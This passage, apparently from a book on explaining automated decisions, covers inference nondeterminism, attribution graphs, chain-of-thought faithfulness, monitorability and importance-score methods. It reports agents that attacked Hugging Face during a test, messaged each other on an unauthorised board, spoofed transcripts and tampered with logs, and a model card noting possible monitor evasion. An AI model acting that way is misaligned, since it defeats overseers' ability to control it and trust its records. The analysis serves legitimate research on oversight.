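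Computers keep a limited number of digits, so rounding can make the result of a long addition depend on the order of the terms. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. Many engineers assumed that the order varied because a graphics chip does thousands of calculations at once and they finish in an unpredictable order.

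Thinking Machines Lab argued in September 2025 that the main cause of the variation is instead the changing load on the server (quoted in Willison, 2025). Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that each calculation may be repeatable for a given batch, while the answer still depends on which batch a request lands in. A seed doesn't prevent this variation because it fixes only the deliberate randomness in picking tokens.

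The differences are tiny, but when two tokens have nearly equal scores, they can change which one is chosen, and every later token depends on that choice. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test of one prompt run alone, with 7, 31 or 127 copies of itself, and among 127 other requests. Four of the five outputs were the same, while the output from the batch with 7 copies diverged at token 58. Because the test used only one prompt, it shows that this can happen but not how often. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities across several chips, models and batch sizes, and found that they varied negligibly near 0 or 1 and significantly between 0.2 and 0.8. If that pattern carries over to decisions, replays are least reliable for borderline applicants, who probably have the most reason to request them.

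Engineers can remove the variation, but doing so slows the model down. The lab rewrote the core calculations so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. With that change, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), 1,000 repeated runs gave identical outputs. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) cites a slowdown of 61.5% for the lab's version and reports an average of 34.35% for its own. Later designs try to slow only the requests that need reproducible outputs. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the standard calculations and fixes the batch size and layout, so that a protected request always goes through the same operations in the same order. A lender could reasonably use this for credit decisions and leave it off for its customer-service chatbot.

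Without such measures, a mismatch is poor evidence of tampering, and the original output has to be kept because it may be impossible to regenerate. The auditor can still submit the recorded input many times and count the refusals. If 600 of 1,000 runs end in refusal, she learns that the system refuses this applicant about 60% of the time, which a trace of the single decision could not show. But even an exact replay only reproduces the output. It does not establish whether the reasoning text that a model writes along the way describes how it reached its answer.

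### Proving that the announced rule was applied

An auditor can trace or replay a decision only if allowed to see the rule. Lenders often withhold theirs, partly as a trade secret and partly because applicants who knew the table could arrange their affairs to suit it. Kroll and colleagues propose cryptographic methods that let outsiders check a secret rule for what they call procedural regularity, which means roughly that the decision-maker applied the same rule to everyone and fixed it before knowing whom it would affect.

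The basic tool is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. In a common version, the lender takes the file containing its points table, adds a long random key, and runs both through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string and that nobody knows how to reverse:

commitment = H(points table, key)

The lender publishes the string and keeps the table and key secret. If a court later orders it to reveal them, anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the published string. Changing even one number in the table would give a different string, and finding a false table and key that produce the same string is computationally infeasible. Without the key, a competitor could guess the table by trying plausible ones until one produced the published string.

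A commitment by itself shows that a table existed on a certain date, but not that the lender used it. To show that the lender used it, the lender also commits to the applicant's recorded inputs and to the decision, and adds a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The proof shows that applying the committed table to the committed inputs gives the committed decision. If the lender uses the same commitment to the table in its proofs for the applicant and her neighbour, they can verify that the same table produced his approval and her refusal without seeing the table. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* applies the same tools to government access to encrypted data, where the rules may be secret, and adds a public record that officials can't back-date.

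Systems that use chance also need a safeguard against manipulation of the seed. In a visa lottery, an official who controls the seed could run the draw thousands of times and keep the result he prefers, and a replay from that seed would reproduce it. To prevent any single party from steering the result, Kroll and colleagues suggest building the seed from a number chosen by the applicant, a value the agency committed to beforehand, and an identifier that is hard to change, such as a social security number.

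These methods can't stop a dishonest lender from committing to a meaningless file, or from destroying the key and refusing to open the commitment. Observers would know that the lender had misbehaved but not what it was hiding, although a court could assume the worst. The proofs can also be too slow for some applications. They cover only the inputs on record, so they wouldn't detect that a missed payment in an applicant's file was somebody else's. Nor do they prevent a lender from fixing a discriminatory rule in advance and applying it to everyone. A lender can partly address this problem by proving facts about the rule itself, for example that an applicant's score would have been the same if her recorded gender were reversed.

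An applicant who receives only such a proof knows that the lender followed its table, but she doesn't know what the table contains. She would still need the lender to tell her that her missed payment and her debts led to the refusal, which it could do without publishing the rest of the table.

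## Reproducing the steps of a neural network or language model

Anyone with access to a neural network can print out its steps as completely as those of a points table. Whether the printout explains anything depends on what the intermediate numbers stand for. Suppose the lender replaced its table with a very small network:

h = max(0, M + D − 1)

score = 20M + 15D + 10J + 25h

The intermediate value h, which engineers call a neuron, is 1 when an applicant has both a missed payment and heavy debts, and 0 otherwise. The applicant who meets all three conditions therefore still scores 70. The network gives the same result as the table for every applicant, and its trace is about as readable because h stands for something people can name.

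In networks that learn from data, a neuron rarely stands for a single fact, because training adjusts the numbers until the predictions are good and does nothing to tie each neuron to one fact. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports that one neuron in a language model often responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts. A common hypothesis is that these models represent more concepts than they have neurons, and so spread each concept over many neurons. There is also far too much arithmetic to read. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a model performs billions of computations for every word. A full printout of them would be faithful, but nobody could learn from it why the model refused a loan.

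Instead of reproducing every step of a neural network's arithmetic, researchers can translate the arithmetic into fewer and more meaningful units, which loses part of it. With a language model, they can also read the chain of thought, the reasoning text that the model writes before its answer, but this text is not a record of the arithmetic.

### How researchers build an attribution graph

The best-known translation is Anthropic's attribution graph, a diagram of the intermediate steps a model takes to produce one output token for one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues built these graphs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. Both are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each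 position. The method replaces the MLPs and keeps the attention parts.

1. Train a stand-in for the MLPs. It consists of "features", up to 30 million of them for Haiku. Training minimises the squared difference between the stand-in's output and the MLPs' real output, plus a penalty for having many features active at once. In the largest Haiku version, about 235 features are active per token on average. Such features are usually easier to interpret than neurons.
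2. Put the stand-in where the MLPs were. The result is the replacement model.
3. Fit it to one prompt. Researchers copy the attention patterns from the original model's run and add a correction wherever the stand-in's output differs from the real one. The final output then matches the original exactly.
4. Calculate the links. The contribution of one feature to another is the first feature's activity multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. These contributions add up to the second feature's input, so each feature has something like a small points table of its own.
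5. Remove the parts with little influence on the output. The default settings cut the number of features and other nodes about tenfold and the share of behaviour explained by about 20%.
6. Label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.
7. Test the graph on the original model, by suppressing a group of features and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

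The last step is necessary because the correction in step 3 guarantees the right output, whatever route the replacement model takes to it.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The clearest example is Haiku's graph for the prompt "36+59=", which contains several parallel paths. One uses only the last digits, and leads from "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" to "the sum ends in 5". Others use rough size, and lead from numbers near 36 and near 59 to a sum around 92. Together, the paths give the answer, 95.

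When the researchers suppressed the "ends in 6" features, the model answered 98. The sum stayed about the same size, but its last digit was that of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, but the model answered 91, and Ameisen and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from the exact digits. The test still supports the claim that the two kinds of path are separate.

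*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that a language model, when asked how it had got the answer to an addition problem, described the method taught in schools: add the last digits, carry the 1 and then add the tens. The model probably learned this explanation from the many people who explain sums this way in its training text, but learned a different method of adding when it was trained to produce correct answers. The method it described is valid arithmetic, so only tracing the model's internal steps shows that it did not use that method. Similarly, a lender that asks a language model why it refused an applicant may get a plausible explanation that does not describe how the model reached its decision.

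### What the graph leaves unexplained

The biggest gap is attention. Because step 3 copies the attention patterns, the graph shows which information moved between places in the text but not why. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that marks a correct option, but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. In a loan file, the equivalent would be a graph that begins after the model has selected the missed payment as the fact that matters. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a way to explain attention patterns and include them in the graphs.

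The replacement model also makes errors. Without corrections, the one for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, though the researchers had left out the prompts on which the original was most confident. Each correction appears in the graph as an "error node", which feeds into later steps but has no inputs, so researchers cannot trace it further back. In the graph for one request for malicious code, disguised with scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node.

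Two scores measure how much the features cover. Completeness gives partial credit for each step whose inputs come from known features, while the replacement score counts only influence that can be traced all the way back to the prompt. A representative graph for the 18-layer model has a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, so about 39% of the influence on the output starts from an error node. Pruning a graph to make it readable reduces coverage further. For one prompt, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 27 lowered its completeness from 0.87 to 0.58.

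Even a complete graph could mislead if its features were labelled wrongly. The researchers first mistook a feature for "6 plus 9" for a general feature for sums ending in 5, and features for arithmetic are much easier to label than features for creditworthiness. The graphs also show only active features, so they miss cases where the model gave an answer because something had switched a feature off.

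For these reasons the graphs are better for refuting an account than for supplying a full one. For example, we can reject the account that the model adds by the school method, because suppressing a few features produces an error that carrying would not produce. That finding holds even if the graph misses much of the detail elsewhere. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) claims only that the graphs "(partially) reveal the steps". According to Neuronpedia, groups including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind have helped to replicate and extend the results. The tools work on models whose weights are public, so a lender that rents a closed model over the internet can't build a graph.

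### Whether the chain of thought mentions what changed the answer

Most people who want to know how a language model reached a decision read its chain of thought. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought and found that 244 treated it as a way of interpreting the model. Among the medical papers, 16 of 42 did so.

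A chain of thought is more plausibly part of the process than Haiku's account of how it did its sum, because the model writes the chain of thought before the answer and every later token depends on the earlier ones. The chain of thought could still leave out whatever determined the answer.

Chen, Benton and colleagues tested for such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025; results summarised in Young, *Lie to Me*, 2026). The researchers asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they inferred that the hint had influenced it and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. The six kinds of hint included an expert's opinion and a supposed leak from the answer key. When a hint had changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint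 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

To apply the test to the loan, the lender would add a line to the applicant's file, such as "The branch manager thinks this one should be refused." If that changes an approval to a refusal, and the reasoning text mentions only her debts, the text has left out what changed the decision. The lender would need to test many files, because identical runs can differ and a single change might be chance.

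These percentages depend heavily on the model and on how acknowledgment is judged. Young ran a similar test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions, and got 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The share of chains of thought that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost double the earlier figure. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgment. Changing only the method of judging raised the average across all models from 69.7% to 82.6%. None of these numbers measures the faithfulness of chain of thought in general.

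Models acknowledged some hints more often than others. They acknowledged the supposed leak in 79.4% of cases, an expert's opinion in 53.9%, and a claim that they had given the same answer before in 35.5%. If that pattern holds for loans, a reasoning text could easily omit the influence of a manager's opinion.

Young also compared the reasoning text with the final answer the user sees. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases, while the final answer mentioned it in about 28.6%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A lender that keeps only the final answer, or writes its letter from it, therefore discards the better record.

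### Which sentences the answer depends on

Hint tests look for missing causes. It is also possible that the causes in the text did no work, and that the model would have given the same answer whatever it wrote. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure this sentence by sentence. They cut the chain of thought just before a sentence, let the model continue from there 100 times, and record the final answers. They do the same with the sentence left in. In the first set, they keep only the continuations that begin with a sentence of clearly different meaning, because a paraphrase would reveal little. The importance of the sentence is then

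importance = D_KL[ p(answer | sentence replaced) ‖ p(answer | sentence kept) ]

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero if they are identical.

They applied this to a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, using ten mathematics problems that it solved between a quarter and three-quarters of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect attempt at each problem, which gave 20 reasoning chains averaging 144 sentences. Sentences containing plans or doubts about earlier work mattered more than those containing recalled facts or calculations, although calculations were the most common type.

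In one problem, the model must work out how many binary digits (bits) it takes to write the base-16 number 66666. It first reasons that each of the five digits needs four bits, which gives 20. That is wrong because the first 6 is 110 in binary, which takes only three bits. In sentence 13, the model turns to converting the number to decimal, which leads to 419,430 and the correct answer of 19. In the resampled continuations, the chance of a correct answer falls over sentences 6 to 12 and jumps at sentence 13. An older test, which interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately, misses the jump because the model hasn't done the calculation yet.

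This method shows readers which lines mattered, which the five-step loan trace did not. It takes a lot of computation, since a chain of average length could need more than 14,000 continuations. It can also underrate a sentence whose content the model would have written later anyway. The follow-up paper, *Thought Branches* (2025), uses repeated resampling to measure how resilient a sentence is to removal. The evidence comes from mathematics problems that one model found difficult, and it is unknown whether a decision about a loan file has such turning points.

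### The dispute over what the text is worth

Barez and colleagues hold that a chain of thought can't count as an explanation without independent checks. They require its steps to be sound, to affect the answer, and to include all the relevant causes. The hint tests show chains that leave out relevant causes. Barez and colleagues also cite chains with unsound steps, such as one where a model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16 and then, without comment, uses the correct value of 13. Following the written steps would give a different result, so the model must have found the 13 in some way that the text doesn't show.

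Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the hint test treats incomplete texts as unfaithful. Any short account of so much arithmetic has to leave things out. When they ran the test on three small models, it labelled at least 80% of chains unfaithful in every setting. They then replaced each chain that had failed with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting. In those cases the model had been relying on the chain even though it didn't mention the hint. They also found that a hint can act through a chain that never refers to it. For example, the manager's remark might lead the model to dwell on the applicant's debts, and that passage might then produce the refusal.

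Their other argument is weaker. If the omission is only a matter of compression, they reason, then some of the model's other attempts at the same question should mention the hint. They estimate the chance that at least one of k chains does so:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of chains sampled, c is the number that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For one model, with an expert's opinion as the hint, the figure came close to 90% with 16 chains. But if only 8 of 128 chains mention the hint, a single chain has about a 6% chance of mentioning it, while the chance that at least one of 16 does is about 67%. An applicant receives only one explanation, which may not mention the manager even if one of the other 15 would have.

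The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since both accept that a chain can omit something that changed the answer. Barez and colleagues don't demand that the text match the computation one to one, and Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains are faithful. For somebody who has to explain a decision, the possibility of an omission matters more than what it is called, because the omitted factor may be the one the applicant would have challenged.

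Another reply is that the role of the text depends on the task. A model can copy "the answer is C" from a hint without reasoning at all, so it doesn't need the text. When a problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing down intermediate results, the text has to contain some of them, as it does with 419,430. The title of a 2025 paper by Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind states the practical consequence: *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. This argument seems right, but it helps least with ordinary loan decisions, because a current model can easily apply a threshold to three yes-or-no facts without writing anything down.

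### GPT-6 Astra and monitorability

Much of the recent work examines monitorability, which is whether somebody who reads the text can detect what the model is doing. This is a narrower question than whether the text is faithful, since a text can reveal a plan to cheat even if it falls well short of a full explanation. In a December 2025 OpenAI study that used 13 evaluations, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only the model's actions, according to a summary by Winsome Marketing.

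OpenAI's newer flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, has made this harder. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card, which reports "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. In its safety overview, OpenAI adds that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. Those findings come largely from tests in which researchers instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show that it does so in normal use. OpenAI has seen no sign of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text and infers that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning, which fits the argument about necessity.

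Astra also uses a looped design, in which the same layers process the text several times, so the model can do more of its work without writing anything. The safety experts Fortune (2026) interviewed were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard. Pachocki had co-written a 2025 paper that, according to Gizmodo, called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile".

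The value of reasoning text can therefore change when a provider replaces its model. A lender that uses this text in its explanations should repeat the hint tests after each replacement, just as it would retest its standard letters after changing the threshold.

### What an agent's log establishes

An agent is a language model that can act, for example by searching the web, running programs or sending messages. Its software usually records each action and the result, which brings back something like the trace of a rule-based system.

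Suppose an agent handles the applicant's loan. The log records that it fetched her credit report, opened a web page about her employer, ran the points table, got 70 and sent a refusal. If the log is genuine, it establishes what the agent did, in what order, and what information it had received before refusing her, but not whether the web page affected the decision. The agent may have ignored the page, or the page may have been enough for it to refuse her whatever her score. A chain of thought written between the actions might help, subject to the caveats above. A better check is to run the agent repeatedly with and without the page and compare how often it refuses her.

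An investigation in August 2026 had to separate actions from motives on a much larger scale, after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI to work out what had happened. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* summarises the counts among their findings: roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged over 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and 700 of them joined the attack.

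The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring software worked. They had to infer this motive partly from what the agents wrote, and a message to another agent, like a chain of thought, is not guaranteed to reveal what produced an action. Thousands of consistent messages are still much stronger evidence than one.

The records also needed checking. METR identified 7% of the transcripts it examined as spoofed, and Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents' efforts to deceive the scorer included attempts to tamper with logs. Earlier advice to send sensitive logs immediately to a separate system was intended to guard against dishonest organisations, but it also applies to an agent that can write to its own log.

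METR wants future investigations to go further. The Decoder's list of questions includes whether an agent would have been willing to do something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. Investigators could not answer either question from a log of the incident, even a perfect one. They would have to run the agents again under changed conditions to answer the first, and they would need the developer's training records to answer the second.

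## Highlighting core elements with importance scores

Importance scores let an explanation show only the inputs that contributed most to the output. But "contributed" has several reasonable meanings, and the main methods use different ones. They can therefore give different scores for the same loan refusal, even when each is applied correctly.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient is the rate at which a model's output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay the same. Software can calculate the gradient for every pixel in a picture and display the results as a heat map. The brightest pixels are those where a small change would most affect the model's score for a label such as "husky".

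The lender's conditions are either met or not, but its formula also accepts values in between, so it has gradients too. For the applicant, whose M, D and J are all 1, they are:

gradient for M = 20 + 25D = 45

gradient for D = 15 + 25M = 40

gradient for J = 10

With this formula, each gradient is also the number of points she would lose if that condition alone disappeared. The three gradients add up to 95, although her score is only 70, because the 25 joint points count in full for both the missed payment and the debts. Gradients are even less helpful where the output has levelled off. If the lender capped scores at 60, a slight change to her file would leave her score at 60, so all three gradients would be zero.

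Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a remedy, integrated gradients, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The method starts from a baseline, moves in a straight line to the case, and adds up the gradients along the way:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here f is the model, x_i is the applicant's value for input i, x′_i is the baseline's value, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at her file. If the baseline has no risk factors, then M, D and J all equal α along the line. The gradient for M is 20 + 25α, which averages 32.5. The same calculation gives 27.5 for D and 10 for J, so the three scores add up to 70. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the case and for the baseline, a property called completeness. The paper suggests a black image as the baseline for pictures and, for text, a vector of zeros in place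 of the numbers that represent each word.

Integrated gradients also satisfy "implementation invariance", so two networks with the same output for every possible input get the same scores. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), some competing methods, such as DeepLIFT, lack this property. However, the possible inputs include some that never occur. Suppose the lender's programmer had written the last term of the formula as 25M²D. Every real applicant would get the same score as before, because M is always 0 or 1. But the integrated gradients would change to 36.7 for the missed payment and 23.3 for the debts, only because the method also considers imaginary applicants with a fraction of a missed payment. The method is therefore better suited to inputs that vary continuously, such as the brightness of a pixel, than to yes-or-no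 facts.

### LIME's local fit

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, requires no access to the inside of the model. It imitates the model's behaviour around one case with something simpler:

1. Make many altered copies of the case.
2. Run the model on each copy and record the output.
3. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, to the results.

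The fit minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + a penalty for complexity

where z is an altered copy, π(z) its weight, f the real model and g the simple formula. The coefficients of g are the importance scores.

Three yes-or-no facts allow only eight different files. If all eight count equally and there is no penalty, the best fit to the lender's table is

g = 32.5M + 27.5D + 10J − 6.25

For the applicant, this gives 63.75 instead of 70, a slight error in the case it is meant to explain. If the fit uses only her own file and the three files that differ from it in one fact, the coefficients become 45, 40 and 10. The wide fit describes each fact's average effect across all files, while the narrow fit describes its effect in hers. With complicated models, the width of the neighbourhood can matter much more. *Explaining Black Box Algorithms* (Watson, 2021) reproduces a diagram by Wachter and colleagues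 in which straight-line fits centred on the same point of a curve run in very different directions because they cover different ranges.

Importance scores also depend on the units of the inputs. In an example from Tajouri and colleagues, LIME explains a refusal with the formula 0.7 × recent defaults − 0.3 × income + 0.2 × age, and they conclude that the defaults were the main reason. The applicant has an income of 1,000 and two defaults, so with raw numbers income would contribute −300 and the defaults only 1.4. Their conclusion makes sense only if the inputs were already on a common scale.

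### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Applied to the loan, the method starts from a baseline with no risk factors, adds the applicant's three facts one at a time, and records how many points each one adds. These points depend on the order in which the facts are added, so the method averages them over all six orders.

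| Order in which the facts enter | M | D | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, D, J | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| M, J, D | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| J, M, D | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| D, M, J | 45 | 15 | 10 |
| D, J, M | 45 | 15 | 10 |
| J, D, M | 45 | 15 | 10 |
| **Average** | **32.5** | **27.5** | **10** |

Whichever of M and D enters second gets the 25 joint points, so on average they share them equally. The three averages add up to 70. For n inputs, the formula is

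φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S have the applicant's values. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before input i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP, probably the best-known method of this kind, on Shapley values. They proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The scores and the baseline's output must add up to the model's output. An input that has the same value as in the baseline must get a score of zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs, its score must not fall.

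The proof assumes that someone has already chosen v, the rule for what the model outputs when some inputs are missing, so it doesn't by itself settle which scores are correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the theorem leaves this choice open and that the choice affects the scores. Most models can't run with an input missing, so the software has to substitute another value.

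Computing the scores exactly also takes a lot of computation, because the number of sets doubles with every input and exceeds a million at 20 inputs. Software therefore samples some of the sets or uses shortcuts for particular types of model. *Coalitional strategies for efficient individual prediction explanation* (2021) lists versions for linear models, decision trees and neural networks, but still describes the approach as very time-consuming.

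### Choosing the baseline

The table below gives the applicant's Shapley values for three baselines. The average applicant comes from an invented population in which 20% have missed a payment, 40% have heavy debts and 30% have a new job, and the three are uncorrelated.

| Baseline | Baseline's score | M | D | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk factors | 0 | 32.5 | 27.5 | 10 |
| Heavy debts only | 15 | 45 | 0 | 10 |
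| Average applicant | 15 | 30 | 18 | 7 |

Each row adds up to 70. In the second row her debts get a score of zero, although she would have been approved without them. The zero means only that her debts match the baseline. A lender could therefore give almost any fact a score of zero by choosing a baseline that shares it, which is a good reason to require lenders to state the baseline.

Each baseline suits a different question. The first row compares her with an applicant who has no risk factors. The second answers her question about why she got a loan last year, when she had heavy debts but no other risk factor. The average applicant is a common default in SHAP software and suits a developer comparing many cases, but few refused applicants wonder why they differ from the average. The baseline should generally match the alternative the reader has in mind.

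Watson takes this further and lets the person's aims determine the comparison. In one of his examples, Bert and Ernie have identical medical data and both want to lower their risk of diabetes, Bert without eating fewer carbohydrates and Ernie without eating less fat. Watson computes their Shapley values against different groups of comparison cases, so the same data produce different scores.

### Choosing the output, the treatment of correlated inputs and the number of elements

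The scores so far explain the number of points. Scores can also explain the decision itself, with a refusal counted as 1 and an approval as 0. Against a baseline with no risk factors, the missed payment and the debts then get 0.5 each and the new job gets zero. An auditor who wants to know whether the job counted needs the scores for the points, but the scores for the decision are more useful to the applicant because they don't lead her to think she should have stayed in her old job.

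Correlated inputs make it harder to choose how SHAP should fill in a missing fact. Suppose the file also records whether the lender sent a reminder letter. Everybody who missed a payment got one, nobody else did, and the formula ignores letters. SHAP can draw the missing value from all applicants (the marginal approach) or only from applicants who share the facts already known (the conditional approach).

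| Treatment of missing facts | M | Letter | D | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 30 | 0 | 18 | 7 |
| Conditional | 14 | 14 | 20 | 7 |

Both rows use the average applicant as the baseline. Under the conditional approach, the letter reveals that she missed a payment, so the credit goes to whichever is added first, the letter or the missed payment. The letter gets 14 points even though the model never reads it, and her debts become the most important fact. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) reports that Merrick and Taly, and Janzing and colleagues, have shown that this can happen with conditional SHAP in general.

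The marginal approach is usually better for procedural explanations because it gives a score of zero to inputs that the model doesn't use. But it runs the model on files that could not exist, such as one with a missed payment and no letter, and the model's output on those may be meaningless. The conditional approach avoids such files. It can also help an auditor who suspects that address is a proxy for race, as long as nobody presents the scores as a description of what the software did.

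The last choice is how many elements to show. The letter should name more than the missed payment but leave out the job. To check the selection, developers can set the omitted facts to their baseline values and run the model again. If the decision stays the same, the letter probably doesn't need those facts. To summarize the whole model, developers average the absolute value of each input's score over many applicants, so that positive and negative contributions don't cancel out.

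### Disagreement between methods

With so many choices, explanations of the same decision often conflict. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists about how they compare explanations. They turned the answers into measures, such as how many of the top inputs two methods share and whether the methods give those inputs' scores the same signs, and applied them to popular methods, including LIME, SHAP and several based on gradients. The methods often disagreed, and practitioners tended to choose between them by rules of thumb, such as preferring a method they already knew.

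Disagreement alone doesn't show that a method is wrong. A gradient of 40 for the applicant's debts, a Shapley value of 27.5 and a Shapley value of zero are all correct, because each measures something different. However, a lender can compute several explanations and send the one it likes best. Fixing the method, baseline and output before seeing any results protects against this. When two methods disagree about whether an input matters at all, the quickest way to settle it is to change that input and run the model again.

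### Random weights and deceptive models

An explanation of a model should change if the model does. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In networks that classify pictures, they replaced the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the heat maps before and after. In a second test, they trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels, which left nothing sensible to learn. Plain gradient maps changed. Maps from guided backpropagation, a method that produces sharper pictures by discarding negative signals, changed little when the later layers became random. These maps largely outlined the objects in the picture, so they looked convincing whatever the network had learned.

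The test takes little compute, and anyone with access to the network can run it. But it catches only one kind of failure. A method whose maps change with the weights may still describe the model badly, so passing the test is only a minimum requirement.

Slack and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a dishonest company could exploit the unrealistic files that both methods create. They trained a detector to recognise such files, then built a model that judged real people by race or another sensitive fact but applied a harmless rule to files that looked artificial. Most of the files that LIME and SHAP created triggered the harmless rule, so their explanations largely hid the discrimination. The demonstration used data on criminal defendants, crime rates and credit.

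In the loan example, a file with a missed payment and no reminder letter would be enough to trigger the detector. An auditor can avoid triggering it by using only realistic files, for example by comparing the decisions for pairs of real applicants who differ in little except the sensitive fact. The attack requires a lender that intends to deceive, so we can learn little from it about honest mistakes. But it makes a clean LIME or SHAP report from the company under investigation weak evidence of innocence.

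### Impossibility results

Bilodeau and colleagues make the most general criticism, which is that a high importance score doesn't necessarily mean that raising the input would raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't necessarily mean that changing the input would do nothing. People often make both inferences. For example, a group that evaluated the entry criteria for cancer trials concluded that criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the trials' overall results.

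Suppose a lender scores applicants by adding up points for each fact about them. It gives 15 points to people with no debts, who have no record of repaying any, and also 15 to people whose debt payments take half their income. Applicants in between get fewer. If an applicant whose payments take half her income is compared with a baseline of no debts, her debts get an importance score of zero, because both cases earn 15 points. Yet paying off a small part of her debts would lower her total.

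Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such cases are widespread. Their theorem covers every method that, like integrated gradients and SHAP, is both complete and "linear", meaning that an input which doesn't interact with others gets the score it would get on its own. For any two ways a model might behave near the applicant's file, such as rising or falling with her income, a moderately rich class of models, such as neural networks, contains one of each kind with exactly the same importance score for income. Somebody who sees only the score therefore can't be sure of doing better than guessing which way the model behaves. Even for formulas as simple as ax² − x, with a chosen at random and a suitable baseline, the score had the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time.

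A theorem about all possible models might not matter for the models people actually train, so the researchers also ran experiments on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approvals, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and picked 20 test cases. They then varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the importance scores predicted how the model behaved. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. For integrated gradients, a baseline with every input set to zero was generally worse than one with every input set to its minimum.

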